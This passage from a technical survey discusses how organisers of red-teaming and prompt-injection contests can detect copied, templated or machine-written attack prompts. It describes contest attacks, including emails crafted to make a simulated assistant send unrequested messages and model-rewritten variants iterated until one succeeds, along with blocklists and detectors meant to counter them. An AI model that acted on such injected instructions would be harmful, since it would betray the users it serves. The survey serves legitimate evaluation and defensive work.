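Exact matching can still remove many records. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found that 423,876 of the 868,374 records (49%) were exact copies. Removing copies reduced one dataset from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions, and one contest's submissions from 131,637 to 47,682. Dataset builders reuse instructions across test cases and contestants retry their own prompts, so neither reduction is evidence of cheating.

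### Word overlap

The next test breaks each prompt into overlapping sequences of words and compares the two sets. Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences the prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The film prompts contain five different three-word sequences between them and share two, "the new movie" and "new movie is", so their similarity is 0.40. Longer sequences make the test stricter about word order. "Sleeping horse in ketchup" and "a horse sleeping in ketchup" score 0.80 on single words but only 0.17 on two-word sequences.

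Word overlap doesn't account for synonyms or meaning. "The new movie is awful" scores 0.67 on single words against "The new movie is awesome", higher than the true paraphrase. Word overlap also counts wording that the task requires everyone to use, such as the name of a file the agent must delete, so organisers should remove such wording before comparing prompts.

With 200,000 prompts there are about 20 billion pairs to check, and MinHash is a shortcut for collections of this size. The program applies a hash function to every word sequence in a prompt and keeps only the smallest value. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, because every sequence in the two prompts is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the values match only if both prompts contain that sequence. The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions. For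 the film prompts, about 40 of the 100 values would match, give or take five.

To avoid comparing every pair, the program can split the 100 values into 20 groups of five and compare two prompts only if they agree on all five values in at least one group. The chance that a pair gets compared is then

$$1 - (1 - J^5)^{20}$$

The chance is 99.96% for a similarity of 0.8, 47% for 0.5 and 0.6% for 0.2. It would be only 19% for the film prompts, so these settings work for lightly edited copies but would usually miss a paraphrase.

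### Embedding similarity

Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's approximate meaning, can catch paraphrases. The organiser runs a small language model once on each prompt, searches for the most similar embeddings and flags pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. This takes more computing than MinHash but is practical for hundreds of thousands of prompts. In Sentence Transformers' examples, "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" share no words but have a similarity of 0.67.

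The threshold is hard to choose. Gray Swan's researchers used the same embedding model to look for shared templates in two contests, but set the cut-off at 0.9 in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* and at 0.8 in the later contest. The film prompts' score of 0.89 falls between the two, though it comes from a different model and so isn't strictly comparable.

*Intent Laundering* (2026), a study of duplication in safety datasets, notes that there is no generally accepted similarity threshold and uses an ordinary dataset of school maths problems as a baseline. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were near-identical to others, a far higher share than among the maths problems. A contest organiser would need a closer baseline, such as prompts written for the same scenario by people who had no contact with each other.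 The organiser could then set the threshold so that, for example, only one in 1,000 pairs of these independently written prompts exceeded it.

The best evidence on rewording by language models comes from PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions. In 2025, entrants had to find passages that a model had rewritten from scientific papers. According to the *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025), almost all methods found fewer passages when the rewriting instructions were more complex. Unplagiarised paragraphs were also fairly similar to the source documents. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 passages as relatively easy to detect with embeddings, though with many false alarms. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embedding systems found about 80% of the rewritten passages, but only about half of their flags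 were correct. Reworded contest prompts could be even harder to detect, because they are shorter and everyone is writing for the same few scenarios.

### Strategy and template matching

The loosest test compares how prompts work and ignores their wording. One version removes the part that states the request and compares the remaining template, such as "sleeping ___ in ketchup". In another version, a person or a language model labels the techniques in each prompt, and the organiser applies the Jaccard formula to the labels. Both film prompts would get the label "plain praise", so the pair would score 1.00, but so would any pair drawn from thousands of other sentences with that label.

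Common techniques should therefore count for less. Before calculating overlap, Timm and colleagues exclude any technique that every jailbreak in their collection uses. Discounting common techniques is very important for prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 benchmark templates and found that 99% manipulate the model's instructions in some way, so sharing that broad category is no evidence of copying.

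Unrelated attempts often share narrower labels too. Dziemian and colleagues labeled each attempt in their contest with about four of 27 strategies. If all 27 were equally common and people chose them at random, two unrelated attempts would share at least one about half the time.

Labelling also takes the most time or money of these tests, since someone has to read every prompt or pay for a model to do it, and the labels are unreliable. In *SoK*, one researcher checked a model's labels on 300 prompts and agreed with the full set of broad categories for 87% of them, but with the full set of techniques for only 56%.

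Embeddings can't yet replace the labels. Damianakis and Psounis instructed an embedding model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic, then had a program group similar templates. Two templates from the same benchmark landed in the same group 48% of the time if they used the same techniques, and 9% of the time if their techniques differed. Two templates from different benchmarks landed together 0.2% of the time, even if they used the same techniques. The embeddings seem to have captured each benchmark's style more than its techniques, so an organiser who used them this way would probably miss most strategies borrowed from a public collection.

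Each test takes more work than the one before, so it makes sense to run the easier tests on every prompt and to label strategies only for prompts that matter, such as prize winners.

### What exact matching left in the 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues cleaned their data with only the strictest test, using a hash function called MD5 to remove repeats within each combination of model and scenario. This left 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes from 464 participants.

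This rule keeps identical text sent to a different model or scenario, copies with one changed character, and every reuse of a template with a new target. It seems to remove other identical prompts regardless of who sent them, which would erase the clearest sign that one participant had copied another. An organiser who cares about copying should record who sent each duplicate before deleting it.

The researchers later used embeddings to look for templates that had worked, with minimal changes, in at least three scenarios. They found five groups:

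| Attacks in the group | Scenarios | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

These groups contain 117 successes, 44 combinations of template and scenario, and five templates. A developer who wants to fix the underlying weakness has about five findings to investigate. The 44 combinations matter more to someone who wants to know which harmful actions an agent can be tricked into, because a template that works in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios can do 21 kinds of damage. The count of 117 mostly reflects how often people reused each template. Dziemian and colleagues say they don't know the right way to remove one person's repeated use of a strategy, so they left the repeats in their strategy counts.

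The researchers linked every pair of prompts with a similarity above 0.8 and treated all prompts connected by a chain of links as one group. Two prompts that each have a similarity of 0.8 to a third can have a similarity as low as 0.28 to each other, so long chains can join unrelated attacks. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the average similarity within the groups ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

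Four of the five groups came from one person each, so most of this similarity was people reusing their own work. Only the fifth could involve copying between participants, and its nine contributors may instead have known the same published trick.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that went further and blocked reworded copies as they came in. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user hadn't asked for. The contest had two phases, divided into levels that combined different models, defences and ways of selecting emails for the assistant to read.

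| | Main phase | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to February 2025 | March to April 2025 | |
| Levels | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Participants | 621 | 218 more | 839 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 | 461,640 |
| Unique prompts | 169,598 | 38,497 | 208,095 |

Only 45% of submissions were unique, but participants had good reasons to repeat a prompt. They could try the same email on many levels, and one model responded so inconsistently that the organisers chose not to penalise people for resending a prompt. The total number of unique prompts is the sum of the counts from the two phases, so it may count a prompt twice if it appeared in both.

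The scoring discouraged teams from sharing attacks. Each time another team solved a level, everyone's points for that level fell by 15%, so a team that leaked a working attack would have lowered its own score. Teams could still reuse their own attacks, though. The organisers wanted new ones in the second phase, so they blocked sentences from the main phase's successful attacks, along with paraphrases of them.

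An ordinary blocklist uses one similarity threshold for every sentence. This works poorly because some sentences can be reworded in many ways and others in only a few. The contest's "conformal blocklist" sets a separate threshold for each sentence:

1. Take a sentence from a successful attack and have a language model write *k* paraphrases of it. The organisers used GPT-4o mini.
2. Convert the sentence and its paraphrases into embeddings, and measure how far each paraphrase is from the original.
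3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and use the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(*k* + 1)⌉ as the sentence's threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Measure the distance from each new sentence to every sentence on the list, and block it if any distance is within that sentence's threshold.

Suppose the blocked sentence is "Please water the plants on Friday", the model writes 19 paraphrases and α is 5%. The position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 distances, perhaps 0.18. A second blocked sentence might have paraphrases that all stay within 0.09. A new sentence at a distance of 0.12 from both would be blocked because it is within the first sentence's threshold, even though it is outside the second's.

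The method limits how many paraphrases get through. A twentieth paraphrase from the same model is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the farthest from the original. The organisers used the largest distance as the threshold for each sentence, which blocks the most. (Their appendix labels this setting α = 1, but under its formula the largest distance goes with a small α. The appendix also reverses the inequality in the blocking rule.) For sentences that couldn't be paraphrased, the organisers used a single threshold calculated from all the other sentences' distances.

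Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases by people or other models. It also doesn't limit how often the blocklist stops honest work. If a successful attack contained an ordinary sentence such as "Thanks for your help", the list could block anyone who wrote something similar. The researchers measured the false positive rates of the contest's other defences on 1,000 real business emails, but they give no rate for the blocklist. The contest results also can't be used to judge how well the blocklist worked, because the organisers strengthened several other defences at the same time.

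### Were the prompts human-written?

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the 208,095 prompts as human-written, but there is good evidence that language models wrote some of them. The rules they quote require each entry to be "your own original work" and don't mention AI tools. Five of the most successful teams described their methods, and three of the five reported using text from a language model:

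- Abyss Watchers included fake email conversations written by a GPT model.
- A team called "Enter a team name..." had a model repeatedly rewrite a working email with the same structure and different wording. About one in every 10 to 15 versions succeeded.
- Team 299 combined two email bodies written by a GPT model for at least one level.

The other two teams didn't mention using a model to write text, but they may have. The dataset's documentation describes its contents as "machine-generated and user-crafted attack prompts".

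The researchers don't report any check of who wrote the prompts. They had a language model label most of the unique prompts and reviewed 200 of those labels by hand, but the labels cover whether a prompt was an attack and what kind. It would be more accurate to call the prompts human-submitted. Anyone who uses the dataset as a sample of human writing, for instance to train a detector of AI-written prompts, would be mislabeling some machine-written text as human.

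The second team's method could also have turned a single idea into hundreds of the 208,095 entries, since every rewritten email passes an exact-match test for duplicates.

### Why similar prompts may not be copies

High similarity between two people's prompts has at least five possible explanations, and each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What a reviewer would expect to find |
|---|---|
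| One person copied the other | The later sender could have seen the earlier prompt, and both contain details found nowhere else |
| Both used a public template | An older public text resembles each prompt at least as closely as they resemble each other |
| Both used the same assistant | The assistant produces similar text when given the contest's instructions |
| Both followed the organiser's instructions | Most of the similarity disappears when the reviewer removes wording the task supplied |
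| Both had the same idea | The strategy matches, but the wording and small details differ |

Guo and colleagues developed a test that deals with part of this problem. Instead of measuring resemblance, it measures how much easier a language model finds it to predict a suspect text *P* after reading a possible source *S*:

$$D = \log \frac{p(P \mid S)}{p(P)}$$

If *P* is predictable even without *S*, such as when it uses stock phrases, reading *S* adds little and the score stays low. On pairs of scientific documents, the method found 97% of cases of reuse, and 92% of its flags were correct. It flagged only 0.125% of pairs of news articles about the same event.

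This is promising, but a one-sentence prompt contains much less evidence than a document. The test also can't distinguish copying from a shared source. If two people adapt the same forum post, each prompt will make the other easier to predict, even though neither person has seen the other's work.

### Borrowing from exam security

Examiners have a similar problem with students whose answers match. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) studies statistical tests that count two students' identical answers and compare the count with what chance would produce. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that two students who didn't copy would match on question *i*, the expected number of matches is the sum of the $\pi_i$, and a count far above it is suspicious.

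A contest organiser could treat each scenario as a question and the participant's main strategy as the answer. Matches on rare strategies would then be much stronger evidence of copying than matches on common ones. Suppose two people attempted the same 20 scenarios and used the same strategy in 12 of them. If the strategies were common and the chance of a match was 50% in each scenario, 12 or more matches would happen about a quarter of the time. If the strategies were rare and the chance was 10%, that many matches would happen less than once in 10 million.

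Those probabilities hold only if the matches are independent, which is less plausible in red-teaming than in an exam. A person who finds a good template tends to use it everywhere, so two people who each learned the same template from a blog post could match in all 20 scenarios without ever being in contact. Romero and colleagues warn of the same problem with students who had similar educations, and they consider the tests suitable only for flagging possible copying.

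Comparing every pair of participants also produces false positives. A contest with 464 participants has 107,416 pairs. If the test wrongly flags one innocent pair in 1,000, it will flag about 107 pairs even if nobody copied. Examiners correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence before they flag a pair, so they miss some real copying.

Looking for rare shared mistakes is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Two prompts that both contain the misspelling "kechtup" deserve more scrutiny than two that only mention ketchup. Text left over from another task is even better evidence. If a prompt for a calendar assistant refers to a shoe order, and someone else's earlier prompt for a shopping assistant contains the same order, the calendar prompt's writer probably copied the earlier prompt and forgot to remove the order. A reviewer should still check whether the shared mistake or detail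 comes from a public template or the contest's instructions.

Showing that one participant had access to another's prompts can help confirm that a match came from copying. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* flagged 151 pairs of students with unusually similar exam answers. The researchers had seating plans for two of the courses, and all seven flagged pairs in those courses had sat next to each other. In a contest, participants might have access to each other's prompts through a shared team or chat group, and linked accounts can provide further evidence.

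Timing can show that the first person to enter a prompt didn't copy it from the other person's entry, but it can't prove that the second person copied the first. The organiser should compare when each person first tried the text, because someone may test a prompt for days before submitting it. Even then, the person who entered it first may have taken it from the other in a private conversation.

Many people can also benefit from one leaked source without copying each other. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016) simulated exams in which some students knew certain questions beforehand. When 10% of students knew 11 of the 80 questions, checking for changes in question statistics identified all 11 and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. In a red-teaming contest, the equivalent might be a sudden rise in success on a few scenarios among unconnected participants.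 Someone may have posted a working prompt, but a change to the model could also cause the rise.

Finally, the organiser can search public jailbreak and prompt-injection collections for an older version of the text. The merged collection that Damianakis and Psounis released is a convenient place to start because it has 444,498 distinct instructions. If a match predates both submissions, the two people probably drew on the same source, so the organiser has little reason to accuse either of copying the other. The submissions may still break a rule that requires original work. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because prompts also circulate in private groups and in posts that no collection includes.

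## Detecting machine-written text in adversarial prompts

A reviewer who suspects copying can compare two prompts for shared details. A detector of machine-written text gives a score but, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, no evidence that anyone could check. An organiser who uses a detector therefore depends on its error rates, which vary enormously with the kind of text. Few researchers use these tools on crowd work. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style and only five had run a detector.

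### How detectors work

The oldest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so very predictable text is more likely to come from a chatbot. But people write predictable sentences too, and later methods try to account for that.

DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. One model changes a few words in the passage *x* and repeats this to get *k* altered versions. Another model then calculates how probable each version is. The score is

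$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where the $\tilde{x}_i$ are the altered versions. A chatbot has usually picked likely words already, so most changes make its text less probable and the score is high. Changes to human writing have more mixed effects, which keeps the score closer to zero. Fast-DetectGPT, a later version, needs much less computing.

Binoculars (2024) uses two similar language models. It measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides that by how improbable the same model's predictions are under the other. A strange topic tends to raise both numbers, so the ratio partly corrects for it. A low ratio suggests machine writing.

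Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram, builds one. They train a neural network on human and machine-written texts, then run it on many more human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags as machine-written. They pair these with similar machine-written texts and retrain the network on both, which lowers the false positive rate.

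Organisers can also ask a chatbot whether a text is AI-written. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, compares asking with no help, with three pairs of human and machine examples, and with a description of how the two styles differ. Examples don't always help. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) tested Alibaba's model Qwen3-14B on Reddit posts and found an AUC of 0.498 without examples and 0.502 with 16, where 0.5 is chance.

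*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) tested four OpenAI models as detectors on survey answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 6% of the answers as AI-written, while the more capable GPT-4 wrongly flagged 42%. Current models may be more accurate, but an organiser should test one on prompts known to be human-written before relying on it.

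A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds while its model writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about 50% of unmarked text. Unmarked text would have 130 or more favoured tokens out of 200 only about once in 75,000 times. But it would have 13 or more out of 20 about 13% of the time, so the count may be weak evidence in a short prompt.

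*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) describes watermarks as strong evidence when the provider cooperates but useless otherwise. Chambers and Kelley note that OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool and said it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing.

### Error rates on ordinary text

Commercial detectors now do very well on long passages that a chatbot wrote from a simple request. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested earlier versions on a wider range of lengths. The table shows how much AI-written text each detector missed, with Epoch AI's results in the first two rows and Jabarian and Imas's in the last two.

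| AI-written text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 words, simple request | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| About 500 words, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Under 50 words | 0–7% | 0–20% | Rejected some texts |
| After a commercial rewriting tool | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |

The ranges cover different genres and models. The third row leaves out news because there seem to have been only nine short news items, too few for a useful rate.

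False positives were rare. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. On human texts under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the genre.

An organiser probably wouldn't match these results on short text. For their main results, Jabarian and Imas chose cut-offs for each genre to suit their own passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novel excerpts. An organiser without labelled prompts wouldn't know which cut-off to use.

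Free detectors are considerably weaker. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set nine of them to flag 1% of human documents. At that setting, Binoculars caught 74% of the AI-written ones, while RADAR, a trained classifier, caught 24%. Cutting the texts to 50 words lowered Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. The AI-written documents came from models that were already old, and results depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly but did worse than chance on MPT, an older model.

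Paraphrasing lowered the detection rates of all nine detectors, though sometimes only slightly. Binoculars fell from 74% to 68%, and Lastde, another predictability test, fell from 41% to 18%. Human writers who use a paraphrasing tool also risk being flagged. Binoculars flagged 14% of paraphrased human documents, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%.

Studies of commercial detectors have produced very different results for rewritten text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram detected at least 95% of it in every genre. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero detected fewer than 4% of academic abstracts that had been rewritten by AI and then processed further to sound human. Different rewriting methods probably explain much of the gap, so we can't use either figure to predict how well detectors would work in a red-teaming contest.

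Text written jointly by a person and an AI is even harder to classify, partly because people disagree about whether it should count as AI-written. The same study had AI refine human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38–49%, although neither flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015. Binoculars flags edited text much less often. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit human-written peer reviews at four levels. When set to flag 0.1% of human reviews, Binoculars flagged 0.6% of the lightly edited ones and 9.2% of the most heavily edited. Pangram would therefore produce many unwanted flags in a contest that allows AI editing but forbids AI drafting, and Binoculars would miss most offenders in a contest that forbids both.

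### Who gets wrongly flagged

Detectors have a history of wrongly flagging text by people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors. The detectors labelled more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The wrongly flagged TOEFL essays used more predictable wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the American essays' vocabulary, false positives rose, which suggests that plain vocabulary caused at least some of the errors.

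Newer results depend on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT's release.

| Detector | Type | Manuscripts wrongly flagged | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Predictability | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
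| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same human edits made some detectors more likely to flag the text as machine-written and others less likely. One of the researchers works for the editing company, but that seems unlikely to explain such large differences. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't separate the effect of writing in a second language from that of academic style. It does show that an off-the-shelf detector can be useless on a particular kind of writing.

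Chambers and Kelley looked for a similar bias against autistic writers by running an old OpenAI detector on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, and the researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic or rule out AI use in the newer posts.

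Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports false positive rates of 0.07% on Spanish Wikipedia, 0.08% on Arabic Wikipedia and 0.015% on Japanese product reviews. These are the company's own figures for edited articles and reviews, so they are weak evidence of the error rate on a one-line prompt that mixes Yoruba and English. A crowd recruited for its range of languages would contain many of the people most at risk of a false flag, who could lose a prize or their account as a result.

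### Why adversarial prompts are a hard case

No known study has tested an AI-text detector on red-team prompts. Researchers have tested many other detectors on such prompts, but those detectors distinguish attacks from ordinary requests. For example, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a classifier to recognise jailbreaks, whether a person or an AI wrote them. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) evaluates one system on both jailbreaks and AI-written text, but as separate tasks.

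Detectors will probably make more errors on red-team prompts than on essays, because many of the prompts are very short and their content can be unusual. A predictability test would probably classify "Sleeping horse in ketchup" as human-written, because few sentences about sleeping horses continue that way. The prompt would get the same score if a chatbot had written it, so unusual content can hide AI authorship even when no one intends it to.

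A pasted template can have the opposite effect. A human-written jailbreak that has appeared on hundreds of web pages may be repeated so often in a model's training data that the model can predict every word, which makes the prompt look machine-made. Predictability also varies greatly between templates. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), a predictability score separated one hand-written template from ordinary prompts almost perfectly (AUC 0.97) but did slightly worse than chance on another (0.43). A red-teamer's choice of template could easily affect the score more than whether a person or a machine filled it in.

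Many attacks also imitate another voice, such as that of a doctor, a system administrator or a marketing email. Epoch AI found that detectors miss more AI text when a model imitates a particular author, and the miss rate for scientific writing was 24% to 29%. A person who imitates a corporate email may also sound like a chatbot. Code and mixed languages are a further problem because most published tests of the detectors use ordinary prose in a single language.

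Odd characters can make detectors flag many human-written texts as machine-written. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human documents. A simple predictability test that had flagged 1% of the originals flagged 98% of the altered versions, and Binoculars flagged 62%. On a second collection, the simple test flagged all 1,440 documents. Red-teamers often experiment with strange characters, so prompts they wrote themselves could set off these detectors. Removing the invisible characters returned the simple test's false positive rate to 1%. As with duplicate checks, the organiser should clean a copy and keep the original.

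Organisers could measure at least the false positive rate on real adversarial prompts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT, where any flag was almost certainly wrong. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the false positive rate rose when "mixed" verdicts also counted. Organisers could run a similar test on the red-teaming attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected before ChatGPT. Those attacks come from one paid task in English, though, so the results might not carry over to prompt injections.

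### Comparing prompts with models' own answers

General detectors ignore something the organiser knows, which is the assignment. A task-specific signature test uses it:

1. Give several language models the contest's instructions and have each write many entries.
2. Convert these entries, the signatures, into embeddings.
3. Convert each submission into an embedding and find its similarity to the closest signature.
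4. Flag submissions above a cut-off, which the organiser sets using prompts of known human origin.

If the task is to find harmless prompts that look violent, the models might keep suggesting tomato sauce on a white carpet. A submission about tomato sauce on a pale rug would then score high. The method assumes that models give similar answers to the same request. *Human Texts Are Outliers* partly supports this assumption, since the machine-written texts in its data were more similar to each other than the human-written texts were.

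Zhang and colleagues tested this on crowdsourced surveys. Four OpenAI models answered each open-ended question at five randomness settings, which gave 20 signatures per question. The researchers compared these with 643 real answers from 2021 and 1,884 from 2023 and 2024. The answers averaged 14 to 33 words, about as short as many prompts.

| Similarity cut-off | 2021 answers flagged | 2023–2024 answers flagged |
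|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.80 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.16% | 2.1% |

At 0.70, the test flagged slightly more of the answers that people had certainly written themselves, probably because answers to the same question share so much vocabulary. At 0.90, it wrongly flagged one of the 643 older answers. Telling the models to answer with a particular sentiment, to get more varied signatures, raised the share flagged at 0.90 to 0.47% of older answers and 3.3% of newer ones.

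The low false positive rate is encouraging, but the study can't show how much AI use the test missed, because nobody knows which of the newer answers were AI-written. Some AI answers barely resembled the signatures. One began by offering to help and asked what the question was, presumably because the worker had pasted a chatbot's reply without giving the chatbot the question.

Yu and colleagues measured the detection rate, but on much longer texts. Their version, Anchor, has a model review the same paper and measures how similar a submitted review is to the model's. With Anchor and Binoculars both set to flag 0.1% of human reviews, Anchor caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews and Binoculars caught 17.1%. Anchor also caught more of Claude's reviews (59.6% against 43.5%) but slightly fewer of Gemini's (59.7% against 61.5%). Asking GPT-4o to write as different kinds of reviewer barely changed how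 well existing detectors recognised its text.

Anchor was much less sensitive when the ideas came from a person. When the researchers condensed human reviews into bullet points and had a model write them up, Anchor caught only 5.8% of the results at its strictest setting. This might suit a contest that lets people develop their own ideas with a chatbot, but not one that forbids any AI-written wording.

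Red-teaming raises further problems. Models may refuse to write the signatures, although an organiser can choose one that will. Participants revise their prompts after seeing the target's replies, so the final version probably differs more from a chatbot's first draft. An honest person can also write a prompt that resembles the signatures by choosing the most obvious idea. The test is therefore better at finding unoriginal prompts than at proving who wrote them, which may be enough for an organiser who mainly wants variety.

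Organisers can also add instructions to the task text that make a model's answers recognisable. *Safeguarding Crowdsourcing Surveys from ChatGPT through Prompt Injection* (Wang, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) describes survey questions with instructions that make a model include a specific word or choose a specific option. The handwritten instructions worked 98% of the time. That figure measures how often the models followed the instructions, not the share of cheating workers the method would catch. The method works only if the worker gives the chatbot the organiser's text, and red-teamers are unusually likely to recognise a prompt injection.

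### One prompt or many

Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on what any detector can learn from a text alone. The limit depends on the total variation distance *T* between human and machine writing. This is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector,

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + T - \frac{T^2}{2}$$

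and the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than *T*. If *T* is 0.5, the best possible AUC is 0.875, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 51% of AI text.

The theorem doesn't give a value for *T*. For 500 words of ordinary chatbot prose, *T* must be close to 1, because Pangram classified all of Epoch AI's human and simple AI passages correctly. For four-word prompts about horses and ketchup, it may be close to 0, in which case no future detector will help.

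Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* by considering several texts from the same source. As long as *T* is above 0, enough independent samples can bring detection accuracy as close to 100% as desired. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*T*², so halving *T* requires about four times as many samples.

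This is the argument for pooling results by account. Suppose a test catches 60% of AI-generated prompts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, which is far too many for judging single prompts. The organiser instead takes ten prompts from each account and requires at least four flags. If each prompt has probability *p* of a flag, the chance of reaching four is

$$P = \sum_{j=4}^{10}\binom{10}{j}p^j(1-p)^{10-j}$$

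Someone whose ten prompts were all AI-generated (*p* = 0.6) has a 94.5% chance of reaching four flags, compared with 1.3% for someone who wrote all ten alone (*p* = 0.1). A person who used AI for five of the ten would reach four flags about half the time.

The number of prompts has to be the same for everyone. An honest person who submitted 40 prompts would have a 58% chance of collecting four flags, so a fixed limit on flags would mostly catch prolific participants. The ten prompts should also be distinct, not versions of one template.

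Even then, the real gain from pooling is smaller, because errors on one person's prompts aren't independent. If a detector mistakes someone's formal English for a chatbot's once, it will probably do so again. Pooling reduces random errors but doesn't correct this bias. Suppose the 10% false positive rate is an average, with nine in ten honest people at 5% and the rest at 55%. The share of honest accounts with at least four flags is then 9%, seven times the figure for independent errors. Nearly all of those accounts belong to the one in ten people whose writing the detector often misclassifies.

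No known study has measured this correlation for red-teamers. An organiser could estimate it by having some participants write ten prompts each under supervision and checking whether the false flags cluster among a few people.

### Estimating the share of AI text without accusing anyone

An organiser who wants to know how common AI use is doesn't have to decide who used it. If a share π of prompts is AI-generated, the flagged share *q* consists of correct flags and false ones. With detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F*, *q* = π*D* + (1 − π)*F*, and solving for π gives

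$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{D - F}$$

If a test flags 26% of prompts, and it catches 80% of machine-written prompts but also flags 5% of human-written ones, the estimated share of machine-written prompts is (0.26 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 28%. With 500 independent prompts, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way.

Mistakes about the false positive and detection rates can change the estimate more. If the false positive rate is really 10%, the estimate falls to 23%. If it is 5% but the detection rate is only 60%, the estimate rises to 38%. A detector's advertised error rates are therefore a poor choice for this formula unless they were measured on similar prompts.

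*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* applies this kind of correction to 161 summaries by Prolific workers, who had no instructions about AI. The researchers' classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries, and correcting for its errors gave 35.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.8% to 43.0%. The correction was small because the researchers had trained the classifier on the same task, and its false positives and false negatives roughly cancelled out.

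It makes a bigger difference to Zhang and colleagues' AI judges. The judges' detection rates are unknown, but assuming a rate of 100% gives the lowest possible estimate for each judge.

| Judge | 2021 answers flagged | 2023–2024 answers flagged | Lowest corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
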